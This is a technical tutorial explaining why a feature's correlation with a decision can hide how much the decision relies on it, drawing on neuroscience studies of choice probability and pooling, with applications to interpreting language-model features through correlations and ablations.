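# Why a feature's correlation with a decision can hide how much the decision relies on it: redundant and distributed readout

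## What decision correlations measure and what reliance means

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, reaches a decision through the joint activity of many parts. To find out which parts matter, researchers often start by recording them and checking which ones vary with the decision. Neuroscientists have done this with single neurons in monkeys for more than thirty years, and researchers who study the internals of language models do much the same when they search for units whose activity tracks an answer.

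An internal quantity can rise and fall with a network's decision even if the decision doesn't depend on it. The network can also use a quantity that barely moves with the decision. Collecting more data does not prevent either case from being misread.

*Feature* here means any such internal quantity, for example the activity of one neuron or artificial unit, or a direction in the space of a network's activations.

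### A decision as a weighted sum

The usual starting model comes from neuroscience, and Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, gives a compact version. A set of n sensory neurons has responses r₁ to rₙ. A hypothetical decision neuron adds them up, each with its own weight:

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The subject makes choice 1 if the *decision variable* d, a single graded quantity, exceeds a threshold θ, and choice 2 otherwise. The *readout weight* wᵢ is the change in d per unit change in feature i, with all other features held fixed. A real network is not linear, so no single weight applies to every input. The nearest equivalent is the slope of d with respect to feature i at a particular input.

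The *decision correlation* of a feature is the ordinary correlation coefficient between that feature and d, taken while the task-relevant input is held fixed:

C = cov(rᵢ, d) / √(var rᵢ · var d)

Neuroscientists call C the choice correlation. It is convenient because computing it requires only rᵢ and d. But features fluctuate together (neuroscientists call this shared variation *noise correlation*), so a feature's C depends on its neighbours' weights as well as its own. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* describes an extreme case, in which neurons that play no part in a decision still show a clear link to it, purely because they fluctuate with neurons that do.

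A decision can also influence the feature it correlates with. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged their own motion. Neurons in the two areas appeared to have similar tuning, but it mostly reflected sensory input in one area and choice-related signals in the other. In the second area, knowing how neurons responded to the stimulus did not help predict their choice-related activity. A feature can therefore correlate strongly with a decision because it contributes to the decision, because it accompanies something else that does, or because the decision drives it.

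### Three meanings of reliance

*Reliance* is how much the decision would change if the feature changed. People measure it in at least three ways, which can give different results.

One way to measure how much the decision d relies on a feature is to take the feature's readout weight. Another is to set the feature to zero, to its average value, or to its value on some other input, and see how far d moves. Interpretability researchers call all three of these changes to activations *ablation*, which hides the differences between them.

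Suppose a feature has readout weight 2 and its value stays within 0.1 of 5 on every input in the task. Judging by the weight, the decision relies on it a good deal. Setting the feature to zero lowers d by about 10, which may well flip the decision. Setting it to its average, or to its value on another input in the task, barely changes d because all those values are about the same. Its decision correlation is close to zero as long as the other features move d by several units, since a feature that hardly varies contributes little to the variation in d. Someone who looked only at correlation would therefore discard this feature, while someone who zeroed it would rank it near the top, even though both measured correctly.

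In this simple model, removing the feature changes d by exactly the weight times the change in the feature. This equality fails in a deep network, partly because later components respond to the removal and can make up some of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair. Even a large change in d may not change the choice if d started far from the threshold. Anyone who claims that a decision relies on a feature therefore needs to specify which measure they are using and whether the claim is about d or the final choice.

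### Distributed readout and redundancy

Two properties of networks make all this harder, and it is easy to run them together.

Suppose a spam filter scores emails by d = r₁ + r₂ + r₃, where r₁ measures how unfamiliar the sender is, r₂ counts links and r₃ measures the share of capital letters. This is *distributed readout*, which means that several features enter the decision variable d with non-zero weight. If none of the three features can be predicted from the other two, removing the link counter leaves the filter with no information about links.

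If we add a fourth unit that also counts links but has a weight of zero, r₄ always equals r₂. This is *redundancy*, which means that two features carry the same information, so the network still has all of it after losing one of them. r₄ and r₂ have the same decision correlation. Deleting r₄ has no effect on any email, while deleting r₂ removes links from the score even though r₄ still holds the count.

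The two properties can also occur together, because distribution concerns the weights and redundancy concerns the information the units carry. If r₂ and r₄ each have a weight of one half, the readout of links is both distributed and redundant. Averaging out either unit then halves the influence of links on the score, and many emails will stay on the same side of the threshold. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) similarly note that a redundant response pattern in the brain may or may not feed the decision, but it correlates with others that do.

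A network may contain information that plays no part in what it does. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) use the retina as an example in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* In a sense, the retina already contains all the probabilistic information that the eye delivers, because one could always apply Bayes' rule to its activity. They count this information as represented in the brain only if the brain uses it.

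### Choice probability

The measurement originated in experiments on the visual cortex of monkeys. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) reported on 299 neurons from four animals. The neurons were in area MT, which responds strongly to visual motion. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of moving dots for two seconds. Some fraction of the dots drifted together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking towards one of two targets. When the drift was weak or absent, the monkey chose one direction on some trials and the opposite direction on others in response to the same kind of stimulus.

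*Choice probability* compares a neuron's firing on trials where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction with its firing on the remaining trials, all from one stimulus condition. It is the probability that the neuron fired more on a trial drawn at random from the first group than on one drawn at random from the second. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 would mean that the neuron's firing predicts the choice on every trial.

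The average choice probability was near 0.55. Neurons fired about 7% more on trials that ended in a choice of their preferred direction, and only about a quarter of them individually differed reliably from chance. The effect was small, but variation in the dots did not explain it, since choice probabilities were just as high when exactly the same dots appeared on every trial. The positive relationship disappeared when the dots were moved outside the part of the visual field that a neuron responds to. Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkeys probably pool signals from many neurons, since a decision based on only a few would correlate far more strongly with each of them.

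They also leaned towards a causal interpretation, partly because the difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response, which seemed too early for feedback from a decision. The timing is evidence against feedback being the full explanation, although later work has found substantial feedback in such signals. But it doesn't distinguish a neuron that contributes to the decision from a neighbour whose firing merely fluctuates with that neuron's, because both would show the difference equally early.

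Choice probability and decision correlation are nearly the same measurement on different scales. Haefner and three coauthors derived the exact relation in 2013, in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*. If the feature and d follow a joint Gaussian distribution and the two choices are equally frequent, then

CP = 1/2 + (2/π) · arctan(C / √(2 − C²))

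For small C, the choice probability is close to 1/2 + 0.45C. Neuroscientists also invert this approximation to convert measured choice probabilities into correlations, as in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. An average choice probability of 0.55 corresponds to a C of about 0.11, so a typical MT neuron shared about 1% of its variance with the decision variable.

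Many studies correlate a feature with the binary choice rather than with d, and the choice shows only which side of the threshold d fell on. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, write this correlation as the product of the feature's correlation with d and d's correlation with the choice. For a Gaussian d and an even split of choices, the second factor is √(2/π), or about 0.8.

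| Decision correlation C | Choice probability | Correlation with the two-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Even a feature identical to the decision variable reaches only 0.8 in the last column. When the two choices split 90 to 10, the factor of 0.8 drops to about 0.58, while choice probability, by Haefner's formula, is about 22% farther from 0.5 than at an even split. The two measures move in opposite directions although C has not changed, so comparing raw values across tasks with different splits is risky.

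### Decisions in a language model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back in. An *attention head* moves information between positions, for instance from an earlier name to the end of the sentence. An *MLP neuron* (for multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

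Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each direction is a *latent*, which is a feature in the sense used above.

A standard test case is *indirect object identification*. The model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ..." and should continue with "Mary". The natural decision variable is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, with a threshold of zero. The *direct effect* of a head or neuron is what it adds to this difference itself, excluding its influence on later components.

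Measuring d is easier in a language model than in a monkey. A neuroscientist has to infer d from choices and needs an animal that makes plenty of mistakes. Britten and colleagues found their estimates unreliable until they had roughly 100 trials for each choice. In a language model, we can read d exactly on every prompt. Even when a capable model picks "Mary" nearly every time, the logit difference still varies. Feedback is also less of a worry, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones within a single pass through the network. Feedback can occur once the model writes a word and that word becomes part of its input.

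An MT neuron fires differently on two showings of the same dots, so its firing can be correlated with the decision even when the stimulus is fixed. A trained network in ordinary use computes the same activations every time it processes the same sentence, which leaves no variation to correlate. Randomly sampling the next word doesn't help, because that randomness enters after the logits.

Yang and colleagues divide a stimulus into a relevant variable and *nuisance variables*, which change the input without changing the right answer. Examples of nuisance variables are which side of an edge is dark, when the task is to judge the edge's orientation, and the lighting, when the task is to judge a surface's colour. The paper defines choice correlation with only the relevant variable fixed, so both internal noise and nuisance variation can contribute to it in a brain. A deterministic network has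 no internal noise, so only nuisance variation can contribute.

For the sentence about Mary and John, the relevant fact is who does the giving. If John is always the giver but the place, the object and the order of the two names vary, the logit difference and the features both change from prompt to prompt, and C is well defined. If the set also included prompts where Mary gives the drink to John, d would change sign between the two kinds of prompt, and every feature that registers the giver would change with it, even those with no readout weight. The correlation would then mostly show which features carry the task information.

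This makes C depend on the experimenter's choice of prompts. If Mary always comes first in the prompts, a feature that registers the order of the names does not vary, so it has no decision correlation, even though its readout weight is unchanged. A low decision correlation in a language model may therefore only mean that the prompts did not make the feature vary.

### Why correlate when one can intervene

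*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that artificial networks are good for testing neuroscience's methods because researchers can observe and change any unit. They can use an analysis to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then test it with an experiment on the same network. This raises the question of why they would rely on correlations alone.

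One reason to use correlations is that they take less computation than ablations. Correlating 10,000 features with a decision over 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 passes through the network, since each pass yields all the features at once. Ablating each feature separately on each prompt takes ten million. Correlations have much less of an advantage over gradients, because a single backward pass (the calculation used in training) gives the slope of d with respect to every feature on a prompt. That slope is a local readout weight, so it doesn't show what would happen if the feature were removed entirely.

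The other reason seems more serious. An ablation can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, with one feature at zero and the features that usually accompany it still active. Later components respond to that unusual combination, so the change in d mixes the feature's ordinary role with the network's reaction to its absence. Measuring a correlation avoids this problem because it leaves the network in its normal state, but the result includes variation the feature shares with other features.

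## How pooling over many features shrinks each one's correlation

A feature's correlation with a decision depends partly on how many other features feed into that decision. The arithmetic is simplest when the features vary independently of one another.

Take N such features, each with variance σ², and let the decision variable be their plain average:

d = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Every readout weight is then 1/N. Because feature i is independent of the others, it covaries only with its own contribution to d, which is rᵢ/N. This gives cov(rᵢ, d) = σ²/N. The variance of d is the sum of N equal terms of σ²/N², which also comes to σ²/N. Putting both into the formula for C gives

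C = (σ²/N) / √(σ² · σ²/N) = 1/√N

Each feature correlates with the decision variable d at 0.1 when there are 100 features and at only 0.01 when there are 10,000, even though together they determine d completely. The result also holds when d is the difference between the averages of two equal-sized pools. N is then the total number of features in both pools, and the features in the subtracted pool have negative correlations.

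Each feature's squared correlation with d, 1/N, is its share of the variance of d, and the N shares add up to 1. They still add up to 1 if the weights differ, as long as the features are independent. If one feature among 10,000 has ten times the weight of each of the others, its correlation rises to about 0.1 and the others stay just under 0.01. Because the shares add up to 1, only a few independent features can correlate strongly with the same decision.

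### Noise that enters after the readout

A decision may also vary for reasons unrelated to the features. Wohrer and Machens (2015) account for this in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* by adding a random term to the weighted sum before comparing it with the threshold. The term represents every influence on the choice from outside the sensory neurons.

If this late noise has variance s², the covariance between a feature and d stays at σ²/N but the variance of d grows. The correlation becomes

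C = √f / √N, where f = (σ²/N) / (σ²/N + s²)

Here f is the fraction of the variance of d that comes from the features. If f falls from 1 to 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 drops to 0.07.

Late noise of a fixed size has a greater effect in a larger pool, because averaging reduces the features' fluctuations but not the late noise. If s is a tenth of σ, then with 100 features, f is one half and C is 0.07. With 10,000 features, f is about 1% and C is 0.001, compared with 0.01 without late noise.

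A language model has no such random noise, but parts of the network outside the layer being studied also make d vary. If that variation is independent of the features being studied, it lowers their correlations with d in the same way.

### How many trials it takes to see a weak correlation

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a feature's correlation (statisticians call this 80% *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true correlation is zero. Over n trials, the estimate of a weak correlation scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. To count as significant, it must lie 1.96 of those standard deviations from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard deviations out. So C has to be about 2.80/√n, which means

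n ≈ 7.85 / C²

In an equal pool of independent features, C² is 1/N, so the researcher needs nearly eight trials for every feature in the pool.

Screening thousands of features at once takes more trials. Among 10,000 features with no relation to the decision, about 500 will pass a 5% test by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. An estimate must then lie about 4.56 standard deviations from zero instead of 1.96, which multiplies the number of trials needed by 3.7.

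| Independent features in the pool | Correlation of each | Choice probability of each | Trials to test one feature | Trials when screening 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 780 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.514 | 7,800 | 29,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 78,000 | 290,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.501 | 780,000 | 2.9 million |

These figures assume that the researcher can measure d directly. If the researcher can see only the two-way choice, each correlation is about 0.8 times as large, and the experiment needs about 1.6 times as many trials.

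Suppose a screen tests 10,000 features on 1,000 prompts, and all the features contribute equally to d. After the correction, nine in ten such screens would flag no features. Any feature that was flagged would have an estimated correlation of at least 0.14, about fourteen times its true value, because a smaller estimate can't pass with so few prompts.

The recordings from area MT had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For dots with no overall direction, Britten and colleagues had about 70 trials per neuron. Their pooled choice probability for these trials was 0.553, and a neuron with exactly that true value would reach significance at the 5% level only about one time in eight. A quarter of the neurons did, probably in part because true values varied across neurons. When Britten and colleagues computed each neuron's choice probability separately from its odd and even trials, the two estimates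 correlated at about 0.5 across neurons. They also found that most values above roughly 0.7 to 0.8 arose by chance, since such values appeared mainly in neurons with few trials.

### From one feature to the group

Raising one feature by its standard deviation, σ, changes the average, d, by σ/N. The standard deviation of d is σ/√N, so d moves by 1/√N of its standard deviation, which equals the feature's correlation with d. A correlation of 0.01 therefore accurately measures how little the decision relies on that feature alone. Holding the feature at its mean would remove one ten-thousandth of the variance of d.

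A group of features can correlate strongly with d even when each feature correlates weakly. The average of any k features from the pool correlates with d at √(k/N). For a pool of 10,000, that is 0.1 for 100 features, 0.5 for 2,500 and 1 for all of them. If we hold every feature at its own average, d stops varying.

The contrast is even greater when features move together. Raising all 10,000 by one standard deviation shifts d by 100 times its usual standard deviation. A change in the task-relevant input can have this kind of effect because it pushes many features towards the same answer. Their responses to the input add up, while their independent fluctuations largely cancel. Pooling therefore both makes the decision more reliable and weakens each feature's correlation with it.

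When Britten and colleagues combined the trials of all the neurons, the choice probability was 0.557 for motion in the preferred direction, 0.553 for random motion and 0.534 for motion in the opposite direction. Each differed from chance (p < 0.0005). Keeping only the neurons that differed significantly from chance on their own would have discarded most of a population with a clear relationship to the choice.

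### Shadlen's pooling model

Researchers came to pooling models because single neurons seemed surprisingly good at discriminating motion. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, compared how well monkeys and single MT neurons could discriminate weak motion. On average, the neurons did about as well as the animals. The neurons' low choice probabilities counted against the idea that a monkey relied on only a handful of them, although their performance alone would suggest that a handful could be enough.

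A large pool would explain the weak correlations, but not why the animal isn't more sensitive than its neurons. Averaging 100 equally sensitive, independent neurons should improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome raised this problem in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* and pointed out that the benefit would be smaller if the neurons' noise were correlated.

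In *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996) built a simulation that had to match the monkeys' sensitivity, the weak link between each neuron and the choice, and the modest correlation between pairs of neurons. It drew responses from the recorded MT data, averaged them within pools of neurons, and determined the choice on each simulated trial by comparing the averages. They could then compute a threshold for the simulated observer and a choice probability for each simulated neuron, as they had for the real monkeys and neurons.

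The best match came from pools of at least 100 weakly correlated neurons. To get this match, Shadlen and colleagues had to include neurons with a broader range of sensitivities than they had recorded. They thought this was because the brain also pools neurons whose preferred direction differs from the one the monkey is judging. The experimenters had tailored the stimulus to each neuron they recorded, so their sample favoured neurons well suited to the task.

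The model also included late noise, which degraded the pooled signal. It was small compared with the noise a single cortical neuron typically carries, but it can still matter a good deal once averaging has reduced the neurons' own noise.

Wohrer and Machens explain that the model needed choice probabilities as well as sensitivity because sensitivity alone cannot show how many neurons the brain uses. A readout can become more sensitive either by using more neurons or by counting each neuron's spikes for longer. The original comparison counted spikes over the full two seconds of each display, but later experiments suggest that monkeys often decide within a few hundred milliseconds. Counting for too long makes single neurons look more sensitive, relative to the animal, than they are.

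### Estimates of pool size

Published estimates of the minimum number of sensory neurons needed for a typical decision range from 10 to 1,000, according to *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* (Jiang, Purushothaman and Casagrande, 2015).

They modelled a different stage of vision, the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Their monkeys reported which side of a screen a faint stimulus had appeared on. The average neuron had a threshold of 54% contrast, compared with about 6% for the animals, so a single typical neuron could not have been enough for this task. Choice probabilities still averaged 0.54 when the screen was blank.

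Jiang and colleagues simulated pools of 1 to 512 neurons. As they added neurons, the simulated observer became more sensitive and each neuron's choice probability fell. Adding noise after the pooling stage lowered choice probability further and made the observer less sensitive. The model that best fitted the monkeys used about 50 to 200 neurons and gave more weight to the more sensitive ones. For comparison, a choice probability of 0.54 corresponds to about 130 equally weighted neurons if they are independent and there is no noise after pooling.

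Estimates of pool size also depend on the task. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, discusses recordings in which choice probability averaged 0.67 while monkeys judged depth in a moving pattern. With settings close to those that Shadlen and colleagues considered most likely, the pooling model can produce a value that high only if the pool has fewer than ten neurons. Parker notes that a different level of correlation between neurons might allow a larger pool. He also puts the original MT estimate at 50 to 100 neurons, whereas Shadlen and colleagues give at least 100. All these numbers come from fitting a model, and they can change substantially if its assumptions about correlation or late noise change.

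### Correlations too large for a large pool

The formula for independent features also gives the maximum pool size for a measured correlation. The average MT neuron had a decision correlation of about 0.11, so an equally weighted pool of independent neurons could have at most about 80 members (1/0.11² ≈ 83), and fewer with any late noise. For a choice probability of 0.67, the limit is 7.

These numbers are tiny for a brain area. Parker cites estimates of 100,000 to 150,000 neurons in a 1 by 1 by 2 millimetre piece of cortex. If 100,000 independent neurons contributed equally, each would have a choice probability of about 0.501, and an experimenter would need more than a million trials to distinguish one neuron's value from chance. Britten and colleagues measured a correlation about 35 times larger than this model predicts.

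The link to the choice was widespread among the 299 neurons in the sample, which would be unlikely if the brain used only 80 neurons. An electrode sampling at random from 100,000 neurons would hit one of those 80 less than once in a thousand attempts. Matching the stimulus to each recorded neuron improves the odds, but hardly enough, since many neurons in the same small region have similar preferences.

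If 10,000 independent neurons each had a correlation of 0.11 with one decision, their shares of its variance would add up to about 120 times the total, which is impossible. Feedback from the decision may account for some of the excess, as Parker argues, but the neurons are also not independent. Those in Shadlen's pools shared some of their variation, and in the 1,000-neuron simulations of *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, clear choice probabilities appeared only when neurons shared variation.

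## How shared variation separates correlation from readout weight

When features share variation, each one's covariance with the decision variable d includes a contribution from every feature it varies with. Take d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Nr_N as before, and let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance of features i and j while the task-relevant input is fixed. (Σᵢᵢ is then the variance of feature i.) A feature's covariance with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the separate terms, so

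cov(rᵢ, d) = wᵢΣᵢᵢ + (the sum of wⱼΣᵢⱼ over all other features j)

To get the variance of d, multiply each feature's covariance with d by that feature's weight and add up the results. Dividing cov(rᵢ, d) by the standard deviations of rᵢ and d gives the decision correlation. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* puts this in matrix form, which covers all the features at once:

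C = S⁻¹Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

Here C is the list of all N decision correlations, w is the list of weights, and Σ is the table of the features' covariances. S is a table with the features' standard deviations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each entry by its feature's standard deviation. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of d.

A feature's correlation with the decision depends on its own weight and on the weights of all the features it varies with. The other N − 1 terms can outweigh its own contribution or cancel it. With all of Σ, one could solve the equation for the weights, but the correlations alone do not determine them.

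### A hundred features that count and one that doesn't

Suppose 100 features each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.1. Each feature's covariance with d is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, where the 1 comes from its own term and the rest from the other features. The variance of d is 100 × 10.9 = 1,090, so its standard deviation is about 33.0. Each feature's correlation with d is therefore 10.9/33.0 = 0.330.

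Another feature, with a weight of zero, also correlates at 0.1 with each of the 100. Its covariance with d is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and its correlation with d is 10/33.0 = 0.303. The decision does not depend on this feature, yet its correlation with d is only 0.027 lower than that of each of the 100.

The gap between the two correlations shrinks as the pool grows, because a feature's own term becomes a smaller part of the total. Both correlations approach √0.1, or about 0.316.

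| Features in the pool | Read, independent | Read, pairs correlate at 0.1 | Unread, correlates at 0.1 with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.436 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.3164 | 0.3161 |

With 100 features in the pool, a researcher needs fewer than 100 trials for an 80% chance of detecting that a feature, read or unread, varies with d. Detecting the difference between a read feature and the unread one takes about 16,000 trials, or about 1.5 million if the pool has 1,000 features.

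An unread feature can even correlate more strongly with the decision than the features that produce it. For large pools, Haefner gives the limit of a read feature's correlation with the decision as √c, where c is the average correlation within the pool. For a feature outside the pool, the limit is its average correlation with the pool's members divided by √c. If our unread feature correlated with each of the 100 at 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because it reflects their common influence with less noise of its own, its correlation with d would be 0.61, nearly twice that of the read features.

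Redundancy dilutes each feature's correlation with a decision when the decision averages independent features, as in the previous section. But features that carry the same information often fluctuate together. If those shared fluctuations affect the decision, the features' correlations with it are moderate and nearly equal, however many features there are. A screen for high correlations would then find most of the features the decision relies on, along with many it doesn't use.

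Shared variation can also make a feature's correlation larger than the effect of raising that feature alone. For independent features, C matched this effect. In the correlated pool, raising one feature by one standard deviation while holding the others fixed shifts d by only 1/33, or 0.03, of its standard deviation. The correlation of 0.33 is eleven times as large because, when we observe that one feature is high, the other 99 tend to be somewhat high too.

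### Two pools that oppose each other

In many tasks, the model compares evidence for two answers by subtracting the activity of one pool of features from that of another, which cancels variation common to both pools. Suppose we split the 100 features into two pools of 50, weight one pool +1 and the other −1, and keep every pair of features correlated at 0.1. The features' correlations with the decision shrink to 0.095 in size, about what independent features would have, and the unread feature's correlation drops to zero.

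Haefner notes that in large pools of this kind, all that matters is Δ, the average correlation within a pool minus the average correlation across pools. If each pool has n features of unit variance, a feature's covariance with d is close to nΔ in size and the variance of d is close to 2n²Δ, so C is about √(Δ/2) regardless of pool size.

This helps explain why the average decision correlation in area MT was 0.11, which is far too large for a big pool of independent neurons. A Δ of 0.024 is enough to produce that correlation, whether the brain pools 1,000 neurons or 100,000. Such a small Δ would be hard to notice in a recording of one pair of neurons, but it determines nearly all of the measured correlation.

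### A large weight with no correlation

Shared variation can also hide a feature that the decision relies on heavily. Suppose the spam filter from the first section now works with two units. One counts all the links in an email, and the other counts only the links in the sender's standard footer. Spam has more links in its main text than legitimate email does, while footers are the same on average in both. The best score the filter can compute from these units is

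d = all links − footer links

which is the number of links in the main text.

The task-relevant input is whether the email is spam, so we hold it fixed by looking only at legitimate emails. Among these, suppose the number of links in the main text has a standard deviation of 1, the number in the footer has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are independent. The footer count has a weight of −1, equal in size to the total count's weight. But its correlation with d is zero, because subtracting it removes the footer links from d.

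If we hold the footer count at its average, the standard deviation of d rises from 1 to √5, or about 2.24. The average gap between spam and legitimate email stays the same, so the filter separates them less than half as well. A researcher who dropped this unit because it didn't correlate with the score would lose half of the mechanism. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

The correlation depends on how well the filter uses the footer count:

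| Weight on the footer count | Its correlation with d | Standard deviation of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

The correlation is 0.89 when the filter ignores the footer count and zero when it uses the count as well as possible, so a nonzero correlation here indicates a badly chosen weight.

This holds even if the footer count is inaccurate. If the count contains random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best weight becomes −0.8 and the correlation is still exactly zero. If any correlation remained, the footer count could predict some of the fluctuation in d, and a better weight would remove that part.

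### What correlation measures when the readout is optimal

The same reasoning gives a rule for features that do respond to the task-relevant input. Suppose the input changes from one value to another, for instance from legitimate email to spam. Let aₖ be the resulting change in the average of feature k, and A the resulting change in the average of d. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of the quantity concerned gives its *discriminability*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". For feature k this is d′ₖ = aₖ/σₖ. For the decision variable, and so for the behaviour it produces, it is d′ = A/σ_d. (The similarity to the symbol for the decision variable is an accident of notation.)

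The optimal linear readout has the weights that make d′ as large as possible. Increase one weight, wₖ, by a tiny amount ε. The signal A grows by εaₖ, and the variance of d grows by 2ε · cov(rₖ, d). If no such adjustment can improve the readout, the growth in variance per unit of added signal must be the same for every feature. In other words,

cov(rₖ, d) = λaₖ

with the same λ for all k. To find λ, multiply both sides by wₖ and add up over all the features. The left side becomes the variance of d and the right side becomes λA, so λ = σ_d²/A. Substituting this into the definition of the decision correlation gives

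Cₖ = λaₖ / (σₖσ_d) = (aₖ/σₖ) · (σ_d/A) = d′ₖ / d′

Under an optimal linear readout, a feature's correlation with the decision equals its own discriminability divided by that of the behaviour, so the readout weights don't appear in the formula. Yang and colleagues note that this rule holds for any pattern of shared variation that doesn't change with the input.

The footer count alone cannot distinguish spam from legitimate email, so its d′ₖ and its correlation are both zero. Conversely, a unit can correlate with the decision but have zero weight in the readout. Suppose d is a single feature and another unit holds a copy of it with independent noise of equal variance added. The best readout gives the noisy copy zero weight because it adds no information to the original. The copy's discriminability is 1/√2 of the original's, so its correlation with d is 0.71.

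The same optimal readout can therefore put a large weight on a feature that is uncorrelated with the decision and no weight on one that is strongly correlated with it. In both cases, the correlation reflects how much information the feature carries about the task by itself, not whether the network gets that information from the feature.

The rule is instead useful for testing whether a readout is efficient. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* presented a test for optimal weights that does not require knowing how the neurons' noise is correlated. An experimenter can measure d′ₖ and Cₖ for one neuron at a time, get d′ from the animal's performance, and check whether the three values fit the rule.

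### Why adding features may not help

If the 100 correlated features in the earlier pool all respond equally to the input, their shared variation moves them all in the same direction, exactly as a change in the input would. This is an *information-limiting correlation*, and averaging cannot remove it without also removing the signal. The pool's d′ is 3.03 times that of a single feature, and it cannot exceed 3.16 times however many features we add. By contrast, 10,000 independent features would reach 100 times.

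Under the optimal-readout rule, correlations shrink when additional features raise d′ and otherwise stay the same. Yang and colleagues use this to distinguish independently informative features from redundant ones. The rule also explains why the unread feature was so hard to distinguish from the rest. If it responds to the input as the others do, giving it the same weight as them would raise d′ by only 0.04%.

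Information-limiting correlations are plausible in the brain because many cortical neurons receive input that originates in far fewer sensory neurons. Noise in that input reaches the cortex by the same route as the signal.

Pitkow (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, proposed that single neurons predict choices so well because the brain extracts severely restricted information from the population. Either the population may contain information-limiting correlations, which restrict even a nearly optimal readout, or the readout may ignore correlations and lose available information. A spam filter that ignored correlations would give the footer count a weight of zero, because the count is useless by itself. The count would then correlate with d at 0.89, whereas the rule predicts a correlation of zero.

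In monkeys judging their direction of motion, Pitkow found that correlations in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei and in a cortical area called MSTd were consistent with near-optimal readout with information-limiting noise. Another cortical area had particularly large correlations even though it did not appear to influence behaviour.

The weights can be suboptimal even when the fit is good. Yang and colleagues show that if information-limiting noise dominates the variance of d, a readout can handle the other noise badly and still produce nearly the predicted correlations. In this case, poor weights only slightly reduce the network's performance, and the same insensitivity makes the weights hard to infer.

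### Correlated noise against selective decoding

In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) asked whether neurons correlate with choices because the brain reads them or only because they share noise with other neurons. They simulated two pools of 500 neurons. Half of each pool preferred leftward motion of the body and half rightward. A simulated observer used the neurons to judge whether it was moving left or right of straight ahead.

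In the pure-correlation version, the observer ignored one pool completely. Neurons with similar preferences shared noise, both within and across pools. The ignored neurons' choice probabilities came entirely from this shared noise, and they grew when noise correlation rose more steeply with similarity of preference.

In the selective-decoding version, neurons shared noise only with others in their own pool. Neurons in the second pool now had choice probabilities above the chance level of 0.5 only if the observer gave them some weight, and the probabilities rose with that weight. If the observer treated their firing as evidence against their preferred direction, the probabilities fell below 0.5.

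Researchers could compare both versions with real data because MSTd neurons respond to self-motion through two senses, vision and the vestibular system of the inner ear, which detects head movement. *Congruent cells* prefer the same direction in both senses, while *opposite cells* prefer leftward motion in one and rightward motion in the other. Opposite cells had choice probabilities above 0.5 when monkeys judged their direction of motion using vestibular cues alone, but below 0.5 when the monkeys used vision alone. This means that in the vision-only condition, these cells fired more before choices that went against their visual preference.

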